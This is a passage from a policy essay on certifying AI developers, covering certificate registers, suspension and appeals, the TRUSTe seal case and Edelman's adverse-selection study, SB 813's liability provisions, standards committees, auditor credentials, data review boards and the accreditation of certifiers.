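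The scheme owner should publish a register with each certificate's scope, version, status and date of the last completed check. If a check is overdue, the entry should change to "expired" automatically, so a certifier can't skip a check without customers finding out. Withdrawn certificates should stay on the register with the reasons for withdrawal. Otherwise a developer could lose one certificate and apply to another certifier without disclosing it.

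### Suspension, withdrawal and appeals

Suppose a customer reports that the certified agent paid 12 unapproved invoices in a week. The certifier should give the complaint to someone who did not work on the original audit and ask the developer for the logs. If the logs confirm the payments, the certifier should suspend the certificate, and the developer should stop advertising it until the certifier has tested a fix. If the fix fails, or the developer refuses access, the certifier should withdraw the certificate.

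A suspended developer should be able to appeal to people who had no part in the decision. The suspension should stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise a developer could keep its certificate for months by appealing. But a small company could lose its largest customer because of a mistaken suspension, so there should be a short deadline for deciding the appeal, perhaps 30 days.

People who are not customers and have no contract with the developer should be able to complain too. A songwriter may recognise her own melody in a generator's output, and a data worker knows whether he was paid for last month.

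Writing these rules is fairly easy. Using them is harder, because a certifier that withdraws a certificate usually loses a paying client.

### The TRUSTe seal

TRUSTe, which began awarding privacy seals to websites in 1997, is the best-documented example of a certifier that rarely used its powers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, later took action against TRUSTe, and its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), describes how the seal worked. A company that met TRUSTe's requirements displayed the seal on its privacy policy page. Visitors who clicked on it reached a page on TRUSTe's site listing the company's name, its seals and their validity dates. TRUSTe also promised to review every holder each year to catch new uses of personal data, changes of ownership, and new business models such as a switch to advertising.

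Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested whether TRUSTe's seal identified trustworthy websites. He compared TRUSTe's January 2006 membership list with ratings from SiteAdvisor, an automated website-testing company, for about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large internet provider. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in every sign-up form and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed the sites' programs on virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

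| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites with the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Sites without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

Most certified sites were fine, but they were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the others. For a seal to justify more trust, trustworthy sites must be more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

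In Edelman's data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Certified sites still did worse when Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He did this because certified sites might be more complicated and so have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. The result also held when he allowed for how popular a site was.

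A better objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe measured different things. A site could send its members hundreds of emails a week and still follow TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replied that visitors treat a seal as a general sign of good conduct. His study is therefore a fair test of whether visitors were right to believe this, but a less direct test of whether TRUSTe applied its own criteria.

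TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that on average 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every site that did had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting him. If applicants start out much worse than the average website, rejecting 12% of them and improving the rest may not bring the certified sites up to that average.

### Why the worse sites applied

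Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, the process that drives good cars out of Akerlof's used-car market. A well-known bookshop gains little from a privacy seal because its customers already trust it. A site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses gains much more, so it has more reason to apply if the seal is easy to get. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, and its members in January 2006 included Direct Revenue, whose advertising software could disguise itself as a printer driver to avoid removal.

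Visitors should eventually learn to ignore such a seal, and websites should stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that this takes a long time because some people judge a seal by the companies that used to hold it. TRUSTe's first members were reputable, and Microsoft and eBay still displayed the seal when he wrote. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his measure, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. The 3.4% figure is lower than the 5.4% because it covers all members, not only those among the most popular sites. He had no ratings from the 1990s, so he assumed that sites had not changed their behaviour since.

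A rival seal from BBBOnLine, part of the Better Business Bureau, did better. Only three of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, which Edelman attributes to its more detailed evaluations. But with so few untrustworthy ones, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications and had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because too few sites had joined. A strict scheme may not last unless it gives companies a good reason to apply.

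### More than 1,000 missed reviews

In November 2014 the FTC announced that TRUSTe had agreed to settle charges that it deceived consumers. The complaint alleges that from 2006 to January 2013, TRUSTe failed over 1,000 times to carry out the yearly review it had promised. It also alleges that TRUSTe, which became a for-profit company in 2008, kept renewing the seals of clients who still described it as a non-profit.

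TRUSTe did not admit wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said that the missed reviews involved companies with multiyear contracts and that TRUSTe had reviewed "the vast majority" of them every other year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). His defence points to a weakness in any multiyear certificate. A mid-contract review costs the certifier money and may annoy the client, and no new sale depends on it.

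TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each review it missed, while a seal could cost a client up to $7,999 a year. The final order also barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to keep detailed records of its children's privacy programme for ten years (FTC, 2015).

The missed reviews do not explain Edelman's result, because his membership list dates from January 2006, when the period covered by the complaint had just begun. TRUSTe had given seals to untrustworthy sites, and then failed to recheck many seal holders.

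### Signs that a scheme is going the same way

| Warning sign | What happened at TRUSTe | What to ask an AI scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Holders almost never lose the certificate | Two withdrawals in ten years | How many refusals, suspensions and withdrawals were there last year? |
| Complaints change nothing | TRUSTe required no changes after any of 3,416 complaints received since January 2003 | What happened after each complaint? |
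| The criteria repeat the law | Members had to let people unsubscribe from emails, as federal law already required | Which criteria go further than the law? |
| Checks fall behind | Over 1,000 missed yearly reviews | When did the certifier last check each holder? |
| Outsiders find the violations | TRUSTe cleared Gratis Internet, which New York's attorney general later found had sold 7.2 million users' details | How many violations did the certifier find itself? |
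| Holders do worse than everyone else | 5.4% untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% | Do certified products have fewer incidents? |

The number of withdrawals means little in a small scheme. If 2% of holders deserved to lose their certificates each year, a scheme with 13 holders would still have a 77% chance of having no certificates to withdraw in a given year. In a scheme with 1,500 holders, about 30 a year would deserve to lose theirs, so only two withdrawals in a decade would be a strong sign that the scheme was failing to withdraw certificates when it should.

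Comparing certified products with uncertified ones is the most convincing test, but there are too few frontier developers for it to work well. It would be more practical for agents because many companies sell them, as long as someone collects incident reports for both groups in the same way.

Edelman also suggests two remedies that apply to AI schemes. Regulators could publish complaints about certified companies, much as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. Certifiers could be held liable for careless decisions, since they earn a fee when they wrongly grant a certificate and usually nothing when they refuse one.

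### What makes developers apply

**Customer demand** can reward firms for holding a certificate whether or not it is informative. Edelman points out that a website can measure its seal's effect by showing it to only some visitors and comparing sales. He cites a study of price-comparison sites in which merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Hundreds of firms renewed their TRUSTe seals every year, so they presumably thought the seal was worth the money.

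**Procurement rules** depend less on what ordinary customers understand. A public hospital could refuse to buy a pharmacy chatbot without a valid certificate. This would also help people who are not customers, such as those who wrote the medical texts in the chatbot's training data. But if the rule accepts any AI certificate, suppliers will look for the cheapest one. The hospital should name the schemes it accepts, set a minimum grade for each subject, and check the register on the day it signs the contract.

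**Insurance** can make a suspension costly immediately. If an insurer covered losses from the invoice agent only while the agent's certificate was valid, the developer would have a strong reason to fix the agent quickly. As with AIUC-1, this incentive applies only to losses the policy covers.

**Compulsion** removes the problem of who chooses to apply, because every company above the threshold has to take part. Illinois requires yearly audits. The draft "Great American AI Act" would require checks twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee also reports that in 2024 Anthropic wanted to develop outside testing gradually, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing of frontier models, based on aviation safety. If testing methods are immature, however, the law may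 require a poor test that can be difficult to replace.

**Legal protection** would be a powerful incentive, but it could attract careless developers more than careful ones. Suppose a careful developer expects to lose $1 million a year in lawsuits and a careless one expects to lose $10 million. If a certificate costs $2 million a year and gives complete immunity, only the careless developer gains by applying. The scheme then depends entirely on auditors to detect carelessness, which TRUSTe failed to do reliably even on websites that anyone could visit.

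### How SB 813 dealt with liability

SB 813, sponsored by the AI safety non-profit Fathom, began as an attempt to use this last incentive. Dean Ball, a policy fellow at Fathom and former White House adviser, helped to develop the idea, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). In Hyperdimensional's *Putting private governance into action*, Ball proposed that developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies licensed by a state. Certified developers would be exempt from all tort liability (civil claims for harm) in that state unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a narrower proposal, which protects developers against claims over customers' misuse of their models.

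The bill's protection weakened over 18 months. The Senate Judiciary Committee illustrated the first version with the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. In the example, one of the cars kills a pedestrian, and her family sues.

| Version of SB 813 | Effect of certification or an audit | What it would mean for the family |
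|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defence for anyone sued over injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct | It could not hold either company liable |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care unless evidence shows otherwise | It could sue the car company as usual, but would need evidence against the developer |
| January 2026 | No special protection | It could sue both companies as usual |
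| September 2026 (final) | An audit is relevant but not conclusive | It could sue both, and the court could weigh the audit with the other evidence |

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarises the May version. That version's presumption may have mattered less than it seems, because someone who sues for negligence normally has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection among the provisions of the January version, and quotes the trade association TechNet's complaint that the bill "lacks clear incentives". Assembly amendments in July introduced the rule about evidence.

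Under the final text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. The fact that a developer has had an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm.

### Should a certificate protect a developer in court?

Ball thinks judges and juries are poorly placed to settle technical questions on which leading experts disagree. He also argues that liability can discourage honesty. A developer that discovers an unlikely but serious danger that would be expensive to prevent may keep quiet so it can later claim the danger was not reasonably foreseeable. Under his proposal, the developer would have less to fear from telling its certifier.

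The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis argues the opposite about honesty. Under the first version, the car company would have had a reason not to look for dangers in certified software, because it would have lost its protection only if someone proved intentional misconduct. Once certified, a developer would also have had little financial reason to do more than the certifier required. The analysis adds that Fathom itself hoped to become one of the certifiers.

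Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers for injured people, argued that the protection was unnecessary because courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. It said a developer could use a certifier's good standards in its defence, but an injured person should not have to bear the cost of poor ones. Other opponents pointed out that a developer could have kept its protection even while its certifier was withdrawing the certificate.

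The disagreement is mainly about whether a certifier can judge a developer's care before any harm occurs well enough to replace a court's judgment afterwards. At present, certifiers can't do this for alignment practices. A court should hear evidence that a system passed its tests, but passing doesn't prove that the developer was careful.

The final rule also discourages careless applicants more than immunity would. A developer with complete immunity needs only the certificate. When the audit is just one piece of evidence, the other side can ask what the auditor found, so a careless developer may be paying for an audit that documents its own faults. But the reward is modest. If an audit reduced the careful developer's expected losses by 10%, it would save $100,000 a year, less than the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates.

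The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, warned that even this rule could make companies feel they must buy voluntary audits to defend themselves. It also objected that the bill did not explain who "identifies" a standard or how a court should tell whether it applies. That objection seems right, and the final text does not resolve it.

### Competition between lenient certifiers

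If several certifiers offer the same legal or commercial benefit, developers can choose the least demanding. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a race to the bottom, and Ball acknowledges the risk. He proposes letting the state revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove legal protection from every developer it covered. Developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers with bad reputations.

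The threat may be hard to carry out. In Ball's example, a certifier makes a secret deal with one developer, and a second developer that did nothing wrong also loses its protection. If one certifier covered most of the industry, an official would hesitate to expose all of its clients to lawsuits at once, and developers might decide that the most popular certifier was also the least likely to be punished.

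Smaller measures could come first. All certifiers could apply the same minimum criteria and publish how many applicants they refuse. A developer that wants to switch certifiers should first have to resolve any open findings and let the new certifier read the old one's file. If the state does revoke a licence, clients not involved in the misconduct could have six months to find another certifier, with their certificates marked as under review in the meantime.

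### Small developers

An audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest level costs at least $300,000. That is 15% of annual revenue for a startup that earns $2 million and 0.015% for a company that earns $2 billion. Fees that rise with revenue, like Fairly Trained's, lower the price of the certificate for small companies but not the cost of the audit.

The best way to reduce the cost is to avoid repeating work. A startup that builds the invoice agent on Claude should not have to pay for another examination of how Anthropic trained the model. The certifier could rely on an existing audit of the model, if there is one, and examine only the startup's own data, instructions and tools. SB 813 similarly requires the state to accept, where practicable, audits a company has already had for similar requirements. Ball suggests that some certifiers could specialise in startups or open-source developers.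 This might cut costs, but it would also give those certifiers a reason to be lenient with clients who can't afford much.

The scheme should base the amount of testing on what the product can do and how many people use it, rather than exempt small companies altogether. An exemption is simpler, and it makes sense for laws about catastrophic risk from frontier models. It makes less sense for a pharmacy chatbot, which can give a patient the wrong dose however small its developer is.

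Small developers would also suffer most if courts began to treat a missing audit as a sign of carelessness. The Business Software Alliance asked for a rule that the absence of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The final law does not include one, although such a rule would do little harm to injured people, who could still use any other evidence that the developer had been careless.

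## What standards bodies, professional associations and universities can do

A certification scheme needs people to write its criteria, train its auditors, develop tests, judge hard cases and punish misconduct. Older institutions already do most of these jobs in other fields, so a new scheme owner doesn't have to do them all alone. Agarwal and Nene assign standards and assessment procedures to standards organisations, the measuring tools to academics, researchers and industry, and certification to developers and auditors. Their framework has no separate layer for reviewing hard cases or disciplining auditors.

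| Task | Best suited | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the criteria | A standards body, with a public authority deciding questions of values | It can get many countries and industries to accept one text | It is slow, and companies can afford to send more people |
| Train and qualify auditors | A professional association, with university courses | It knows the work and can update its exams often | It earns fees from candidates |
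| Develop test methods | Universities and public laboratories | Researchers get credit for showing that a test doesn't work | They often lack access to frontier models |
| Review hard cases | A mixed board, similar to a research ethics board | Outsiders vote alongside specialists | It can handle only a few cases |
| Discipline auditors | A professional association | Other auditors can recognise bad work | It may protect its members |

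### How a standards committee reaches agreement

ISO and IEC write their AI standards in a joint committee whose members are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution. These bodies appoint experts, who draft the text in working groups. The committee seeks consensus, meaning general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and then votes, with one vote per country. A draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years.

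Europe's committee for AI standards is JTC 21, which two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that it has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Once a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through a national standards body, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote.

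According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks the finished standard against the law and can then cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The first standard completed in CEN and CENELEC's AI programme was EN 18286, which covers quality management for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The programme also includes standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set a target of the end of 2026 for the delayed standards and asked for a small group of already active experts to finish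 six of the most delayed drafts (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). Meanwhile, the EU postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026).

EN 18286 arrived 38 months after the Commission's request. A developer that replaces its agent every three months would have released 12 versions in that time. Committees are therefore better at writing lasting requirements, such as a duty to give the auditor every test result, than at choosing the test tasks. A scheme could put that duty in a standard and let a smaller technical group update the tasks several times a year.

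Using an existing international standard won't always save time. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not meet the AI Act's quality management requirement because the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their definitions of "risk" and their aims. Developers with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates therefore can't rely on them to meet this requirement. EN 18286 is also a management standard, so it won't settle the questions about training data and alignment either.

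### Do companies dominate the committees?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that technology companies are writing the rules for their own products out of public view. The campaign group counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies (Kroet, 2025, *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*). In July 2025 the group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

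The Commission replied in February 2026 that turning a law into technical requirements takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

Both counts could be right, even though they seem to conflict. The campaign group counted fewer than half of the 300 experts that ITU mentions, and a self-employed consultant might be "independent" in one count and corporate in the other. Outsiders can't resolve this because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who else took part. The Commission admits it has no official statistics.

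A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because someone whose employer pays her to attend every meeting for three years will usually shape a text more than a volunteer who reads the final draft. The EU gives an average of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions in standards work, but that covers every subject, not only AI. Even so, these groups have some power in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and the consumer body ANEC contributed to the standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

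Karen Yeung and her colleague Shaw propose taking politically contentious standards away from the committees. University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their argument that well-resourced firms can weaken the protection of people's rights, and that the Commission should oversee such standards itself, as "common specifications". The AI Act allows this, but the Commission said in February that it would reconsider the option only if the committee's standards proved inadequate.

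On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with real checks on the finished standards, but urges it to press the standards bodies to be more open. The Commission had objected that its rules for expert groups would exclude anyone with a conflict of interest, including every AI provider. That is a good reason not to copy the rules in full, but a weak one for secrecy, because publishing experts' employers would not exclude anyone.

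A certification scheme should separate decisions about measurement from decisions about values. A committee of engineers from AI companies is well qualified to specify how to record a test run, but badly placed to decide whether a novelist must consent before those companies train on her book. A legislature or public authority should decide that, or the scheme owner should do so openly with creators' representatives voting. The scheme should also publish its criteria free of charge. CEN and CENELEC sell their standards through national bodies, but it is hard for a songwriter to complain that a developer broke a rule if she has to buy the rule to read it.

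### What the credentials test

Good criteria are of little use to an auditor who can't apply them. Several associations now offer AI credentials for individuals.

| Credential | Who can apply | What the exam covers |
|---|---|---|
| AIGP, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals | Anyone | How AI works, the laws that apply to it, and how to govern its development and use |
| AAIA, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors | People who already hold a recognised audit qualification, such as ISACA's CISA | AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques |
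| CertifAIEd for professionals, from the engineers' association IEEE | People with about a year's experience of using AI at work | Accountability, transparency, privacy and bias in AI systems |

The AAIA is the closest of the three to an auditor's qualification, since its holders already know how to sample records and document evidence. But the AIGP and AAIA exams are multiple choice, so a candidate can pass without ever tracing a document to its licence or finding out why an agent paid the wrong supplier. An exam also cannot show whether she would report unauthorised payments if doing so could lose her firm the client.

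A practical test would be more informative. Examiners could give each candidate 3,000 documents containing 50 planted violations, along with contracts, download logs and an engineer to interview. They could count how many violations the candidate found and how many licensed documents the candidate wrongly flagged. A scheme could use these results later, because when an auditor finds no violations in a sample, how much that proves depends on how often the auditor misses them.

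### The power to expel

Turning an industry into a profession usually involves training or certification, and sometimes codes of conduct, membership bodies and standardised practices, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025). A code matters most when someone can enforce it. The AICPA, the American accountants' association, can expel a member who breaks its code, and a state board can take away the accountant's licence. ISACA can also revoke a credential for misconduct.

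Expulsion from a professional association is much less of a threat in AI auditing than in licensed professions, because most AI auditing requires no licence. An auditor expelled for hiding an invoice agent's unauthorised payments can keep selling audits unless customers check her membership. A certification scheme could fix this by accepting reports only from members in good standing and checking the association's register before issuing each certificate. Because an association may be reluctant to punish its own members, its disciplinary panel should include people from outside the profession, and it should publish its decisions.

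The AICPA is bringing its members into AI certification through a joint offering with AIUC that pairs AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, calls the joint offering a promising step. It is being piloted, and a full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine.

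Combining AIUC's testers with accountants makes sense because the testers attack the agent, while the accountants bring experience with evidence and a professional body that can discipline them. However, this doesn't fill the gaps in AIUC-1's criteria. The AICPA also has an interest in more audit work for its members, and its magazine calls demand for this kind of assurance a "golden opportunity" for accountants. That is a reason to let someone else decide how much auditing a scheme requires.

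### Why Britain started with individuals

In September 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan to improve the market for third-party AI assurance, which includes audits, tests and certification. The department counted over 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, of which third-party firms were a fairly small part. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) describes the three approaches DSIT compared.

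Under professional certification or registration, an outside body would assess the knowledge and skills of individual AI auditors. This would give auditors a career path and help firms show that their staff are competent, but someone would first have to create the courses and exams. DSIT thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body.

Process certification would instead cover the procedure Priya uses, for example, to test an agent's performance. It could quickly make work more consistent across firms. But it could cost too much for small firms, as cybersecurity certification has for many of them, and a fixed procedure could soon be out of date.

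The third approach is for UKAS to accredit Priya's firm, which would give it a recognised mark of quality. But UKAS needs standards to assess firms against, and few exist for AI assurance.

DSIT chose to start with professional certification and treat the other two as longer-term goals, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Progress has been slow, but in June 2026 BCS, the professional body for computing, began chairing a new AI Assurance Consortium. In its first year, the consortium is due to write a voluntary code of ethics, draw up a skills framework, and list the information auditors need from clients. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) calls these the building blocks of a future professional certification scheme, which would probably start with AI auditing. DSIT also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications opening in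 spring 2026.

Starting with people rather than firms is reasonable while there are few standards for firms to meet, and Priya's skills will still be useful after the tests change. But qualifications did not stop the Gujarat auditors from filing false reports, and testing Priya again will not help if her manager can rewrite her findings to please a client. Britain's plan therefore needs rules for firms sooner than "longer-term" suggests. It should also guard against companies weakening the list of information they would have to give auditors. techUK, a trade association for technology companies, leads the consortium's industry advisory group, and its members include both audited companies and auditors.

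### Universities as researchers, teachers and auditors

Universities are most useful for developing and checking test methods. A company that sells a test that detects copyrighted training data loses money if the test is found to be no better than guessing, while an academic can advance her career by publishing that result. A scheme could therefore pay two university groups to try to make each new test fail before auditors adopt it.

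The difficulty is getting access to frontier models. A method that works on a model with a billion parameters may fail on a frontier model, and few universities could afford to train one. Governments or scheme owners could help by negotiating access for researchers and paying for the computing. The agreement should let the researchers publish unfavorable results after a short delay for security fixes, because the method's record will look better than it is if the developer can veto publication.

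Universities can also teach data auditing. Law students could learn to read data licences alongside computer science students who trace the files, since an audit needs both skills. Under supervision, the students could audit a local hospital's chatbot and learn how messy real records are. An association could then examine the graduates, so that their teachers would not also decide whether they qualify.

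Universities are less suited to full audits of frontier developers, which require strict security and staff who can stay for several years, while doctoral students need to publish and then leave. California's new auditing laws include academic institutions among possible auditors, but smaller jobs, such as the re-checks that engineering colleges did in Gujarat, seem more realistic.

### How research ethics boards work

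Universities have decades of experience reviewing research on people before it starts. In the United States, research ethics boards, called institutional review boards, must have at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns are not scientific, and someone with no other tie to the institution. A researcher submits a plan that explains whom she will study, what could go wrong and how she will get consent. The board checks that she has reduced the risks and that the likely benefits justify those that remain. It can approve the study, require changes or reject it, and can stop a study that causes unexpected serious harm. Members with a conflict of interest in a study can't vote on it.

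The Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) checks the whole programme at institutions that run these boards, including the institution's policies, the board and the researchers. The institution first assesses itself and submits its documents. Experts from other institutions then visit, read records and interview staff, and a separate council decides whether to accredit it. The first accreditation lasts three years and later ones last five. AAHRPP doesn't approve individual studies, so its accreditation, like a management system certificate, doesn't guarantee that a well-run board's decisions are good.

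Scraped training data usually escapes this kind of review. The main federal rules cover research that the government funds or supports, so they normally don't apply to a company building a commercial chatbot with its own money. Even a university researcher may not need a full review. If she doesn't interact with anyone, the rules apply only to information that is both private and identifiable, and they exempt much secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. A woman who describes her depression on an open forum may never have imagined that a company would train on her post, but a board could easily treat the post as public.

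### Reviewing training data in the same way

Suppose a developer wants to train a chatbot on 2 million posts from that forum. Under a certification scheme, it would first send a short proposal to a review board made up of a privacy lawyer, a machine learning researcher, a doctor, a forum user and a member of the public. The proposal would explain why the developer needs these posts and what other data it could use.

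The board would ask what the forum's users expected when they posted, whether the developer could contact them through the moderators, and whether the model might repeat someone's story. It might approve the plan on condition that the developer removes usernames, lets users opt out before training, and tests whether posts can be extracted from the finished model. The approval would cover only this chatbot, so the developer would have to return to the board before using the posts for another purpose, such as a tool that predicts insurance claims.

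A board could not review every website in a large crawl. If a company had 200 data sources, the scheme could send the board only the sensitive ones, such as medical forums, children's videos and private messages bought from brokers. If there were 15 of these and the board reviewed three at each meeting, it would finish in five meetings. Auditors could check the other 185 against ordinary criteria and look for sensitive sources that the company had misclassified.

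The scheme would need to change one feature of the American system by having its review board consider how a trained model is likely to be used. Federal rules tell review boards not to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, which keeps them from blocking research because they dislike its political implications. But much of the harm from training data comes later, when someone uses the model. To limit the board's power, the scheme should list the harms it can consider and let developers appeal.

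The scheme should also pay the board from a central fund. Some American review boards are companies that charge for reviewing studies, and a developer that can choose its board can shop for a lenient one, as it can with auditors.

### When AI companies fund universities

Academics can have conflicts of interest too. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that at least nine academics and civil society representatives in an EU expert group on AI were affiliated with institutions that had funding ties to large technology companies. One was the Technical University of Munich, which Facebook had promised $7.5 million in 2019 for an institute for AI ethics. This doesn't show that the money changed anyone's advice, and a rule against every such tie would exclude many leading computer science departments.

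A university's financial tie to an AI developer can be small relative to its whole budget but large for a single laboratory. For example, a $20 million gift is 1% of a university's $2 billion budget, but if it all goes to an AI laboratory with a budget of $40 million, the developer supplies half of the laboratory's money. A certification scheme should therefore assess funding for individual laboratories and researchers, counting free computing time, model access and paid part-time jobs as well as grants.

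If a developer funds a university laboratory, a historian at that university could still sit on a review board that examines the developer's data, but the laboratory's director should not, nor should a doctoral student who is applying to the developer for a job. For research on test methods, disclosing the funding may be enough if others can repeat the work. An audit relies more on trust because few people will ever see the evidence, so the certification scheme should exclude from audits any laboratory that has taken money from the developer in the past three years.

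## Accrediting the certifiers and checking the accreditors

A customer who cannot judge an AI developer usually cannot judge the developer's certifier either, and in most countries anyone can start selling certificates to AI companies. Under accreditation, an outside body checks the certifier, just as the certifier checks the developer, but that body needs to be checked too.

### One certificate, followed upwards

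Suppose BSI certifies the developer of the invoice agent to ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard. Several other bodies stand behind that certificate.

| Who checks whom | Against what | How often | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI checks the developer | ISO/IEC 42001 | Every year, with a full audit every three | Suspending or withdrawing the certificate |
| UKAS checks BSI | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 | Every year, with a full reassessment every four | Suspending, narrowing or withdrawing the accreditation |
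| Accreditors from other countries check UKAS | ISO/IEC 17011 | Every four years | Suspending UKAS from the agreement under which accreditors accept each other's work |
| The British government monitors UKAS | Accreditation law and a memorandum | At regular intervals | In principle, ending UKAS's appointment |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 has the rules for certifying management systems of any kind, from food safety to information security. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI but does not replace the general standard (ISO, 2025).

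According to NABCB's checklist, the two standards require an auditor to have four years' full-time experience in IT or data protection and at least a year of work involving AI. She also needs 24 hours of relevant training and recent practice in auditing management systems. A team leader must normally have experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but until the end of 2027 experience of information security audits can count instead. These minimums are sensible for checking whether a company follows its procedures, but one year of work related to AI would not prepare an auditor to judge a frontier developer's alignment tests.

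The independence rules are tougher. BSI cannot advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI, data protection or risk management, and it cannot outsource their audits. It must have insurance or an equivalent in proportion to its clients' revenue, which could be expensive for a certifier of frontier developers. But the developer still chooses and pays BSI, which is the same arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat.

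UKAS checks certifiers partly through witnessed assessments, in which its staff watch the certifier's auditors examine a real client. In September 2025, UKAS (2025) was doing this in Britain, the United States, China and India. Seven certifiers, including BSI and Schellman, were close to finishing, and 12 more had applied. On 17 November, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first certifier in the world with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. It already had accreditation from RvA, the Dutch accreditor.

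An auditor who knows that a UKAS assessor is watching will probably be more careful than usual, so witnessing has the same weakness as testing a model that recognises tests. UKAS also does not repeat the audit. It judges whether BSI's staff work properly, not whether the developer deserved its certificate.

BSI's announcement mentioned fears of a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. BSI benefits if buyers share those fears, but the fears have some basis. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, and for almost two years afterward nobody could buy a UKAS-accredited certificate. Companies that wanted a certificate during that time had to use a certifier with foreign accreditation or none. A buyer should look for the accreditor's name on the certificate as well as the certifier's.

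### How other accreditors evaluate UKAS

European Accreditation, the association of Europe's national accreditors, in turn organises a check of whether UKAS meets ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies. According to European Accreditation's *MLA Report 2025* (2026), a team from other countries' accreditors reads the documents, visits the office and observes some assessments. The team agrees its findings with the accreditor at a closing meeting. A separate group then studies the report, and a council of the accreditors themselves makes the decision.

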